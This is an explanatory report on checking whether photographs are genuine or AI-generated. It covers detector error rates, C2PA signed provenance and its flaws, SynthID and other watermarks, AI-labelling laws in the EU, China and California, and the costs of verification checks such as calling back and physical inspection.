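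The improvement also depends on the detectors making independent errors. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 2,475 remain, and only 27% of the flags are right even if it catches all 900 fakes again. Two detectors may well share mistakes, for example if a phone's automatic sharpening triggers both. Tan and colleagues found that four AI models all missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. If the models' errors had been independent, all four would have missed only about 9.9%.

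The models shared fewer mistakes with people than with each other, so a human reviewer is a better second check than another model. But most people and most models were wrong on the same 15.2% of images. Checking evidence from outside the image, for example by calling the repair shop, is better than either.

### What a score can justify

A detector is useful for choosing which cases to examine. In the example, an insurer that investigated the 5,850 flagged claims would examine 6% of its claims, and these would include 90% of the fakes. A detector's score can also justify a step that does little harm if the detector is wrong, such as asking for the original file.

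Refusing every flagged claim would stop 900 fakes but punish 4,950 honest customers. Jia and colleagues accept that a score may be enough to prioritise a review but consider it far too weak for a public accusation. Even a flag that is 77% likely to be right would fall short of the standard the British ombudsman set in the cattle case. An insurer might reasonably rely on a score alone if fakes were very common and mistakes easy to reverse, but neither is normally true of insurance claims.

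A low score is also weak evidence that a picture is genuine. A detector that catches 9.2% of fakes would pass 908 of the 1,000 fakes in the example. Young and colleagues point out that a better detector can make this problem worse, because people trust it more and the fakes it misses do more damage. An insurer also needs to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to learn how many fakes get through.

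## What can signed provenance prove about a photograph?

A detector estimates a picture's history from its pixels. A camera or editing program can instead record that history as it happens and sign the record, so that anyone can detect later changes. The main standard for such records, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

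### From the camera to the adjuster's screen

Suppose a driver photographs a dented door with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera first computes a *hash*, a short string of digits, from the picture's data. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. A common type of hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can realistically make a second picture with the same hash.

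The camera then writes a *manifest*, known as a Content Credential, which has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The *assertions* are statements about the file. One must contain the hash, which ties the manifest to this picture, and another must list what the signer did, such as creating or editing the file. C2PA's implementation guidance also requires the creator of new content to give its source, such as a camera or a generative model. The *claim* connects the assertions to the signer, and the *signature* makes any later change to the manifest detectable.

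The camera has a pair of matching numbers called keys. It calculates the signature with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. Since anyone can create a pair of keys, the adjuster also needs to know whose key this is. A *certificate* is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. C2PA publishes a *trust list* of the authorities it has approved. Web browsers check websites in much the same way.

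Now suppose the driver brightens the picture in Photoshop. The pixels change, so the camera's hash no longer matches. As the software engineer Sean Goedecke explains, Photoshop leaves the camera's manifest unchanged and adds its own, signed with a key that Adobe has certified. The new manifest contains a new hash and refers to the camera's version as an *ingredient*, C2PA's term for an earlier file that went into the current one.

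The adjuster's viewing program recalculates the hash of the brightened picture and compares it with the one in Photoshop's manifest. It then checks the signature and follows the certificate back to an authority on the trust list. It can also check the signature on the camera's manifest, but it can't recalculate the original hash without the original picture. Photoshop checked the original picture against that hash when it opened the file, and recorded the result. The adjuster therefore has to trust every program in the chain of edits as well as the camera.

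### What a valid credential establishes

A valid credential shows that someone with a certain private key signed the file and that the protected parts haven't changed since. If the key belongs to a camera that works as intended, the picture came from that camera. C2PA does not assess whether the recorded history is true. As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, a signature attributes the statements in a manifest to a key but does not certify that they are correct.

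A new photograph of last year's dent could be signed and unedited and still support a false claim. The credential would only make it harder to pass off an old photograph as new. It can't show that a news caption names the right street, or that nobody staged the scene.

Photographing a screen exposes the same limit. The driver could ask an image generator for a dent, display the result on a good monitor and photograph it. The camera would correctly record that its sensor had captured the picture, and the signature would be valid. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. This should help with car doors, but presumably less with receipts, because real receipts are also flat.

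The date of a signed photograph needs separate support, because a camera's clock can be wrong. A signer can send the signature to a timestamp authority, which certifies that the signature existed at a certain moment. This shows that the photograph was taken no later than that moment, but not how much earlier.

### Credentials that disappear

Most failures of signed provenance don't involve an attacker. The blog post *C2PA Investigations* (2025) describes how hard it was to find an ordinary photograph online that still had its credentials. Social networks and publishing software routinely strip a photograph's metadata. On social media this is arguably a sensible default, because the metadata may reveal where someone lives. A screenshot of a photograph also lacks the original's credentials.

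Removing a credential creates no false evidence, but it leaves the adjuster or editor with a picture of unknown origin. This helps a forger whose image generator signs everything it makes, because removing the credential erases the signed record that the picture was generated.

### The camera that signed a flying pug

Nikon launched its first signing service in August 2025 with new software for the Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trust. Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken, a fault Nikon confirmed on September 4. He later obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed file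 was an exact digital copy of the generated image, so it had none of the flaws that come from photographing a screen.

Nikon suspended the service, but that only stopped new users from installing certificates. It then said it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. Revoking a certificate should warn viewers not to trust signatures that depend on it.

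Inspection tools can fail to tell users that a signing certificate has been revoked. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested an AI image that Horshack had signed with a Nikon camera. They ran the test months after Nikon revoked the signing certificate in November 2025, but Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid. Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation.

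C2PA's rules let a program that displays a photograph skip checking whether the signing certificate has been revoked. If the program does check, it must ask an online service about the certificate. C2PA doesn't require the check because this request can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that programs instead download a list of revoked certificates and check it privately, but C2PA forbids this.

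If a thief steals a camera's key in 2027, the pictures its owner signed in 2025 are still genuine, so there is good reason to keep accepting their signatures. C2PA's security guidance for version 2.0 lets manifests remain valid after their certificates expire or lose their approval, and uses timestamps to decide which signatures a revocation affects. But Nikon's fault existed from the start of the service, so no cut-off date could separate sound signatures from doubtful ones.

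### Wrong dates, false locations and expired certificates

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, call their work the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They consider the underlying cryptography well tested and attribute the problems they found to how C2PA combines its cryptographic components.

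Someone can replace the timestamp on a signed photograph, and viewing programs will show the new date without a warning. This is possible because the signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the swap should only make a picture look newer. That could still help a driver who wants last year's photograph to look recent, unless another date in the file reveals its age.

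The location recorded in a signed photograph can be false. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the part of the file that the signature protects. The C2PA standard allows such gaps so that people can remove private details later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location of a signed photograph, and an approved viewing program displayed the false location without detecting the change. An editor who relied on that location might compare the photograph with buildings in the wrong city.

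Credentials can also fail when nobody has altered the file. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed its checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, apparently because a certificate had expired. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a record's credentials could fail while officials are still required to keep it.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes they suggested. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns.

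### How C2PA answers its critics

C2PA's technical group published a reply to earlier criticisms in September 2025, so the reply doesn't address this analysis directly. The group points out that websites and signed PDF documents have long used the same kind of certificates, and that owners can keep a credential valid by adding a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires. A timestamp would probably have kept the Arizona image's credential valid, but someone has to remember to add one to every file.

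C2PA also distinguishes its specification from the products that implement it. This is a fair defence of the specification in the case of Nikon's multiple-exposure fault, which was in the camera. The defence works poorly for the tools that kept accepting Nikon's revoked certificate, because the specification made checking for revocation optional.

C2PA began certifying products in 2025. It says the programme allows third-party testing, and the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, says in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that the programme ensures consistent behaviour. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on what manufacturers reported about their own products, and that nobody examined how the products worked. They studied an early version of the programme, so it may have become stricter since. Still, two approved tools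 gave opposite verdicts on one picture, which is strong evidence that the programme hadn't yet produced consistency.

### Can a lost credential be recovered?

In a Microsoft report, Young and colleagues recommend backing up the manifests of AI-generated and AI-edited pictures. The company that makes the picture keeps a copy of the manifest online and hides the copy's reference number in the picture as a watermark. If a social network removes the manifest, a viewing program can read the watermark, fetch the copy and compare the hashes.

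Young and colleagues trust the result only if the file still has a valid manifest and the hash matches, or if the watermark leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash. They worked through 60 combinations of results from checking manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and 20 of them gave high confidence. Some combinations are more common than others, so the method won't necessarily work for a third of pictures. They expect most files to have no usable record until C2PA is more widespread.

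Requiring a matching hash is a serious limit because platforms often compress pictures as well as removing their manifests, and compression changes the hash. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the mismatched hash doesn't show whether someone compressed the picture or added a dent. Young and colleagues would make such results available to forensic investigators but avoid showing them to the public, who might trust them too much.

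A *fingerprint* is a looser kind of hash that usually stays the same after small changes to a picture. It can match a picture to a stored record even without a watermark. But two different pictures can share a fingerprint, so a person should review the matches. A large database is also expensive to maintain. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful for manual investigations but unsuitable for automatic confirmation.

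### Why an AI image is easier to sign than a photograph

A company that generates and signs an image on its own servers controls the whole process, but a camera or laptop is controlled by its owner, who may be the person trying to cheat. Young and colleagues conclude that ordinary offline devices can't provide high-confidence credentials. The most reliable credentials are therefore those attached to AI-generated images, while insurers and editors mostly need proof that a photograph is real.

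They recommend building protected hardware into cameras and recording in each certificate how secure the signing device is. Version 2.3 of C2PA introduced enforced security levels of this kind. But a high level does not guarantee that a signed photograph is real. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) shows that Google's Pixel camera app, which has the highest level C2PA defines, could be made to sign an AI-generated image as a real photograph.

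An accurate credential can also mislead. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a politician could use an AI tool to erase a speck of dust from it. The new manifest would correctly record that the picture had been edited with AI, and a website that displayed only that fact would make the whole photograph look fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing which part changed, with a small copy of the earlier version. They also argue that a signature on the original file is the only trustworthy defence against a false accusation of fakery.

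### Apple signs at the sensor

Apple (2026) objects that someone can compromise a C2PA record at any point in the editing chain without the viewer being able to tell. Its alternative, Apple Reference Image, came out in September on the iPhone 18 Pro models. In a special camera mode, the sensor signs the raw data before the phone's operating system receives it. Apple calls the result a digital negative. If the user later wants proof, the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers, which turn it into a viewable picture and sign it. Apple says nobody, including its own staff, can see the picture during this process.

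The user can still edit the ordinary version of the photograph. An adjuster who suspected a driver of adding a dent could compare that version with the reference image, which would show an undamaged door.

Apple also handles dates differently. The phone collects a signed timestamp every 15 minutes on average and includes the latest one in the negative. It requests another after the picture is taken. The first stamp shows the earliest time the photograph could have been taken, and the second shows the latest. If the phone has been offline for two days, the stamps may be two or more days apart.

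Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple as saying it can revoke one photograph or every photograph from a given sensor. Devices check photographs against a revocation list they already hold, so nobody learns which picture a person is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues recommended a similar approach for C2PA.

Sam Gregory directs WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, and has worked on C2PA's guiding principles. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), he calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet, but notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Software developers raised the same problem and objected that Apple's promise of anonymity depends on the company's servers, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*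 (2026).

### Who signs pictures in late 2026

Leica and Nikon began adding C2PA to cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Canon has since added it to some professional models. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that in December 2026 Sony opened its verification service, previously for news organisations, to individual photographers with paid plans. The service covers only still pictures, although Sony also sells a video camera that records Content Credentials.

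Phones matter more because far more people have one. Google's Pixel 10 signs photographs. Samsung's Galaxy S25 series added credentials only to pictures with AI edits, so an untouched photograph got none, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (mid-2025). Apple (2026) offers its system only on the iPhone 18 Pro models, which start at $1,199, and users have to switch it on. At launch it was unavailable in China, and people in the European Union could view reference images but not take them.

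The AI companies OpenAI and Google use C2PA, as does TikTok. YouTube has labelled some videos "captured with a camera" since October 2024, using C2PA data from supported devices (PetaPixel, *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future*, 2024). Quinn (2025) lists the broadcaster France Télévisions as an adopter and describes a BBC trial with a Sony camera. But in July 2026 the news industry body IPTC (2026) was still answering basic questions from media organisations that were only considering the standard.

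These examples are of products and companies, and they don't show how many photographs reach an editor with a working credential. In mid-2025 PetaPixel found that almost none of the photographs published online had one. Camera makers told PetaPixel they were waiting for publishers to use the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. A California law may end this deadlock. According to Young and colleagues, it will require large platforms to preserve credentials from January 2027, where technically feasible, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer signing from 2028.

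### Why a missing credential proves little

A rule that treats unsigned photographs as suspect works like a detector whose false positive rate is the share of genuine photographs that are unsigned. The insurer in the detector example has 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 are fake. If none of the fakes has a camera's signature, the rule flags all 1,000, along with every unsigned genuine photograph.

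| Genuine photographs with a credential | Unsigned genuine photographs | Unsigned fakes | Share of unsigned photographs that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97,020 | 1,000 | 1.02% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 4,950 | 1,000 | 17% |

When 1% of pictures are fake and only 2% of genuine photographs have a credential, a missing credential barely changes the chance that a picture is fake. Even when 95% of genuine photographs have one, five in six unsigned pictures are genuine. An insurer that distrusted every picture without a credential would reject thousands of honest customers, though PetaPixel has argued that in an ideal system nobody should trust such pictures.

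The presence of a credential can be much more informative than its absence. If 20% of genuine photographs and 1% of fakes have a valid camera signature, only about one signed picture in 2,000 is fake. But if forgers find a faulty camera and use it to sign 20% of their fakes, the signature no longer helps the insurer distinguish fakes from genuine photographs. Its value therefore depends on how quickly manufacturers revoke compromised keys and whether viewing programs check for revoked keys.

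Even if a photograph's signature is valid, an insurer still has to find out when the damage happened and whether the camera was pointed at a screen.

### People who can't sign, or don't dare to

Young and colleagues point out that as credentials become more common, people may grow more sceptical of pictures without them. This would disadvantage people with older phones or no suitable camera. They might include someone who films an atrocity on whatever device is to hand, often where internet access is unreliable.

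Some people who could sign their photographs have good reasons not to. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that a manifest can contain a photograph's exact location and details about the photographer. C2PA asks companies to make such information optional and lets people remove some of it. But companies can ignore that guidance, and removed details may remain accessible elsewhere. C2PA's own study of possible harms acknowledges that governments could misuse the system and that it could contribute to suppressing speech.

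A signature that leads back to one camera could endanger a photographer in a war zone. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's view that nobody should have to give up anonymity to prove a picture is authentic. All reference images therefore have the same Apple signature. This protects the photographer but deprives outsiders of a useful clue. An editor with five reference images of an explosion can't tell from the signatures whether they came from five phones or one.

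The protection also depends on using the system correctly. A reader of Schneier's blog quoted a warning from Apple that a photograph shared before its reference image is ready may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in to leave someone out.

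## What can watermarks and mandatory AI labels show?

A Content Credential is attached to a picture, so a screenshot or a social network can remove it. A watermark is in the pixels, so a copy of the picture usually keeps it. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's AI made or edited the picture, but many generated pictures have no mark that an editor or adjuster could find.

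### How SynthID marks a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had put its watermark, SynthID, on more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

After the generator finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder adds a watermark by changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice. A second network, the decoder, later scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark.

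Google trained the two networks together. The encoder marked a picture, and the training software cropped, compressed or otherwise edited it. The software then adjusted both networks to make the decoder less likely to miss a marked picture or flag an unmarked one. A limit on visible changes kept the encoder from simply using a stronger mark.

The mark can also contain a message, such as which service generated the picture. A longer message is harder to recover after editing unless the mark becomes more visible. The version Google offers to partners fits 136 bits (ones and zeros) into a picture 512 pixels square.

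### How many matches are too many for chance?

A simplified test shows how a decoder can be confident. Suppose the encoder hides a secret pattern of 100 bits, and the decoder reads 100 bits from every picture it examines. In an unmarked picture each bit is like a coin flip, so about 50 match the pattern. The chance of at least 75 matches is

P(X ≥ 75) = [C(100, 75) + C(100, 76) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000003

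where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. An unmarked picture therefore reaches 75 about 3 times in 10 million. If compression flips a fifth of the bits in a marked picture, 80 still match, and the decoder recognises it.

Choosing a cut-off involves a compromise. The last column below assumes that each bit of a marked picture has a one-in-five chance of flipping, so the number of matches varies around 80.

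| Matches required | Unmarked pictures wrongly flagged | Marked pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 in 100,000 | 0.6% |
| 75 | 3 in 10 million | 9% |
| 80 | 6 in 10 billion | 44% |

A search engine that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 280 at a cut-off of 75 and about 39,000 at a cut-off of 70.

In practice, the bits that a decoder reads from unmarked pictures don't behave like fair coins. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend running the decoder on a large set of unmarked pictures and using the scores to set the cut-off. This is more trustworthy than the formula, but confirming an error rate as low as 3 in 10 million would take more than 3 million unmarked pictures. In their published tests, they set the cut-off to flag one unmarked picture in 1,000, over 3,000 times the rate in the simplified example.

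### Two photographs of a senator

In early July 2026, a picture on Reddit and X appeared to show the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. He had gone into hospital in June and had made few public appearances since, so the picture was easy to believe. On July 8 the fact-checking site Snopes found that it contained Google's SynthID watermark, which had survived screenshots and reposting, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

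The picture came from OpenAI's tools, although the headlines attributed it to Google, which had developed the watermark. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, used OpenAI's checker to identify the picture's source. He also pointed out tangled tubes and waxy skin, but people often see such flaws in real photographs too.

On July 12, McConnell's office released a photograph of him with his wife, holding a newspaper. Some users said it was AI-generated, and others said it dated from 2023. McCullough (2026), in *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023*, tried Google's and OpenAI's checkers, and neither found a mark. That didn't settle the question, so he consulted two forensics experts, who found no sign of AI. A media reporter also matched the newspaper to that day's sports page of *The Washington Post*.

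The first picture needed only one positive result to refute it. For the second, two negative results were just the start of the investigation.

It helps to find the earliest copy of an image before checking it for a watermark. In September, a picture appeared to show the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with Jeffrey Epstein. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found Google's watermark in the earliest versions. Full Fact found that Google flagged some copies of another AI-generated image but not others, possibly because people had cropped, filtered or photographed the copies it missed.

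Snopes told its newsletter readers that it now uses SynthID in practically all of its stories about fake images because the tool is convenient, but Snopes doesn't recommend relying on it alone. The published stories can't show how often SynthID misses a fake, because they cover only fakes that someone has exposed.

### Generators that add no mark

A watermark identifies only pictures whose maker chose to add one. SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures, so it can be used with any generator, but someone running an open-weight model can also skip it. Pictures that OpenAI's tools made before the company adopted SynthID don't have the watermark either.

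Companies that do add marks use different ones. EBU (2026), an overview by the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Meta has its own watermark, called Content Seal, and that TikTok's checker looks for content from its parent company's tools. Google's and OpenAI's checkers each recognise only their own company's output, even though both companies use SynthID. OpenAI's couldn't yet check video. An editor with a suspicious picture may therefore need to try four checkers. If each wrongly flags one genuine photograph in 1,000, using all four could wrongly flag up to four in 1,000.

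Some kinds of evidence are also hard to mark. Young and colleagues note a lack of robust techniques for pure black-and-white images, which could include scanned invoices. Text watermarks are less reliable than image watermarks, especially in short passages, and paraphrasing can remove them, so they would be little help against an invented quotation.

Suppose the insurer with 100,000 photographs, 1,000 of them fake, runs a watermark checker. Six in ten fakes come from generators whose mark the checker can read, and nine in ten of those marks survive, so the checker flags 540 fakes. If it also flags one genuine photograph in 1,000, that adds 99 false alarms, and about 85% of the flagged photographs are fake. At a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10 million, it would probably flag no genuine photographs.

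The other 460 fakes are among more than 99,000 photographs with no flag. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a photograph is fake from 1% to about 0.5%. This modest improvement would shrink if fraudsters learned which generators to avoid. If only 5% of the fakes had readable marks, the checker would catch 50, and 0.95% of the unflagged photographs would be fake. There would still be 99 false alarms, so only about one flag in three would be right. A watermark checker is best at catching people who don't know about watermarks or don't bother to avoid them.

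### Can a mark survive editing?

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of ordinary edit, including crops, rotations, compression and filters. The decoder found the mark in 99.98% of the marked photographs on average, compared with 90.62% for the best rival system. With every edit at its harshest setting, it found the mark in 99.72%. Combinations of several harsh edits were the most difficult, and detection fell to 98%.

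These are Google's own results, and they don't cover deliberate attacks or show how often people make each edit. Jia and colleagues consider the changes a picture is likely to undergo on its actual route, and define a signal's *durability* as the share of those changes it survives. A mark that survives every Instagram filter but is lost when someone photographs a screen might work well for social media but badly for insurance.

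Reports from 2026 describe several cases in which checkers missed AI-generated images. The EBU saw Google's checker miss a photograph of a screen showing an image made with Google's AI. In a small test by eWeek, OpenAI's checker recognised an image from ChatGPT but not a screenshot of it. According to the EBU, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. None of these tests was large enough to give a failure rate.

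People also try to remove marks on purpose, and the EBU mentions tools that claim to do it. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

### What theory rules out

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues reached a more general result in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase it without noticeably degrading the picture or text. They prove that no watermark can be strong if two assumptions hold.

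The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still good enough. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that a long series of them could lead from one good version to almost any other. Under these assumptions, the attacker can produce something equally good that has almost no connection to the marked original. A detector that rarely flags unmarked material won't flag it. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works or have its secret key.

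Both assumptions seem plausible for the driver with the fake dent, who can see whether the door still looks convincing and doesn't mind if the scratches move slightly. They are less plausible for a fake X-ray if the attacker can't tell a good one from a bad one. They also don't fit an attacker who must keep a picture almost unchanged, because a good but different version would be useless.

The proof doesn't establish how much time or money it takes to remove a watermark in a particular case. It also doesn't rule out watermarks that survive a known list of edits, or that take more of either to remove than most people will spend. For an $800 claim, a watermark that took a day's work to erase would deter many amateurs, unless they could switch to a generator that doesn't add one.

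### Marks on genuine photographs

A forger may instead want to add a watermark to a genuine photograph. Someone who wanted to discredit a picture of a politician could then cite a positive result from Google's checker as evidence that the scene never happened.

SynthID's encoder adapts each mark to its picture, so a mark copied from one picture shouldn't work in another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest storing a fingerprint of every generated picture and trusting a mark only if the picture matches one of them. A genuine photograph with a forged mark would have no match. But chance matches become more common as more fingerprints are stored, so a company might have to delete old ones.

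Neither defence helps if someone uses an AI editor to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The mark is then accurate but misleading, as a Content Credential can be.

Checkers can also give false results when nobody has attacked them. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had described five images as made or edited with AI, although the politicians who had posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that the detector was at least partly at fault. A politician could also be wrong, since a member of staff might have used an AI editing tool.

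In other cases, the chatbot that reported the result may have been at fault. In January, The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers from Google's chatbot Gemini about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. In July, Schenk (2026) showed in *Warning* that if a user checked several files in one conversation, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for all the others, so it cleared generated pictures or flagged real ones depending on the order. Google fixed this within days. A low chance of a false match does not prevent a chatbot from reporting the wrong result.

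### Who should be able to check?

A watermark is most useful if anyone can check for it, but public access to the checker also helps attackers, as it does with detectors. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before a company opens its checker to the public, such as using several watermarks or separate keys. If someone learned to defeat one watermark, investigators might still be able to read another.

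Gowal and colleagues warn that publishing the decoder would make watermarks particularly easy to remove. Google keeps its decoder private but lets anyone ask Gemini about a file. In July, journalists had to join a waiting list for Google's separate verification website.

Secrecy also makes the tool harder for honest users to check. An insurer can't inspect a private decoder or choose its cut-off, so it has to trust the company's claims about false alarms or test the tool on its own photographs, and a small test wouldn't be enough for this or any other detector.

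### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to disclose AI content between the companies that provide generators and those that use them. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark generated or manipulated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. This requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had a grace period until December 2, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

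Article 50(4) requires *deployers* (those who use an AI system) to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The law firm Ropes & Gray says this duty had no grace period. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

The law is narrower than the EBU's description of it as requiring labels on all AI-generated or modified content. Providers needn't mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that content in circulation before August 2 doesn't need a mark. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A driver who uses AI to fake a dent for a private insurance claim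 would therefore probably be committing fraud without violating the labeling rules.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that independent experts drew up the code and that it was published on June 10, 2026. The European Commission and the EU's AI Board have assessed it as adequate. Providers that sign it agree to offer a way of detecting their marks, normally free of charge. This makes marks more useful to small newsrooms and insurers, but attackers can also practise on the detection tools. The code partly addresses this by restricting less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists, according to the law firm PLMJ.

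China's labelling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata and warn users about content that seems to be generated. But users can ask a provider for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months, which could help investigators find whoever made a fake.

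California's AI Transparency Act covers generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must include a hidden disclosure in the generated content and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment postponed these duties to August 2, 2026. From January 2027, it also bars websites that distribute AI models from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required disclosures. This may reduce the supply of such generators, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

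All these laws work best on established companies, which have a product to protect and money to pay fines. The laws may give insurers and editors more marks to find, but the people most determined to deceive them have the strongest reason to use a generator that doesn't mark its output.

### When the label is right and the alarm is false

AI-generated images and videos can cause harm even when they are accurately labelled. Chinese authorities imposed a punishment over a generated video of a bridge in Chongqing, treating it as a false alarm even though it was labelled as AI-made. A viewer can overlook a small label, or assume that AI has only sharpened real footage, and someone who reposts a video can crop the label out.

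The label also doesn't show whether the bridge is safe to cross. If Network Rail had found a watermark in the picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster, it could have disregarded the picture, but its estimate of the chance of damage would only have returned to what it was before the picture appeared. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake, that estimate might have been low enough to keep the trains running. Even disregarding the picture assumes that people don't use generated pictures to illustrate real accidents, as someone did after the fatal tiger attack in October.

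## Which checks are still worth their cost?

Network Rail found out whether the Lancaster bridge was damaged by sending staff to look at it, whereas detectors, credentials and watermarks are all ways to check a file. An inspection works equally well whether a picture was generated or retouched, because it doesn't depend on the picture. It costs more than looking at a photograph, so insurers, exchanges and newsrooms have to decide which checks to pay for and how often.

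### What each check costs

The staff costs below assume $40 an hour, as in the newsroom example. Figures marked "est." are rough calculations, not prices that anyone charges.

| Check | Cost | Delay | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer for its own record | $7 (est., 10 minutes) | Minutes to days | The document matches the issuer's copy | The issuer is mistaken or helping the fraudster |
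| Call back on a known number | $7 (est., 10 minutes) | Minutes | The named person really made the request or statement | An accomplice answers, or no trusted number exists |
| Capture in a controlled app | $1 (est.) | None | A phone took the picture at a certain time | The phone photographs a screen or old damage |
| Live video | $13 (est., 20 minutes) | Hours | The object looks the same from angles the checker chooses | The damage is old or staged |
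| Satellite image | Free to $3,750 | A day or more | Something large changed between two dates | Cloud, small objects, restricted areas |
| Physical inspection | $510 to $680 for a small flood claim | Days | The damage exists | The damage is old, or the inspector is corrupt |
| A witness and an official | $20 (est., 30 minutes) | An hour or more | Two people with separate knowledge agree | Both rely on the same report |
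| Waiting a week | About $1 per $1,000 at stake (est., 5% annual interest) | A week | Nothing by itself | Nobody uses the time to look for errors |

Asking the issuer to confirm a document is often the best value. Wu and colleagues recommend that accountants compare a screenshot of a bank transfer with the ledger, and that lawyers compare a picture of a contract with the signed original. A forger can put a convincing reference number on an invoice but can't easily add the matching entry to a garage's books. Zurich discovered the altered cattle valuation this way, but the auctioneer later said he had changed the figure himself. The method's weakness is that an issuer may be on the customer's side.

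The checker has to make the call and find the number independently, because the number on a forged invoice may belong to the forger. Wu and colleagues mention a fraud against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram in which criminals combined cloned voices of executives with faked message threads. An employee who compared the voice with the messages would have found that they agreed, so calling the executive on a number from the company's directory would have been a better test. Calling back doesn't work with strangers, because the checker has no trusted number for them. Nobody had one for Median Strategies, the firm that invented its polls.

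*NFIP Adjuster Fee Schedules* (Maurstad, 2023) lists what the American government's flood insurance programme pays adjusters for losses from October 2023. They earn $125 for a claim that needs only telephone contact, much more than ten minutes' wages, presumably because someone still has to open and close a file. They earn $510 for a site visit if the insurer pays nothing, and $680 if the loss is $1,000 or less. The fee is therefore 85% of an $800 loss. For an $80,000 loss, it is $3,600, or 4.5%. Inspecting a car door should cost less than documenting a flooded house, but inspections will still be expensive relative to small claims.

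### When a satellite can help

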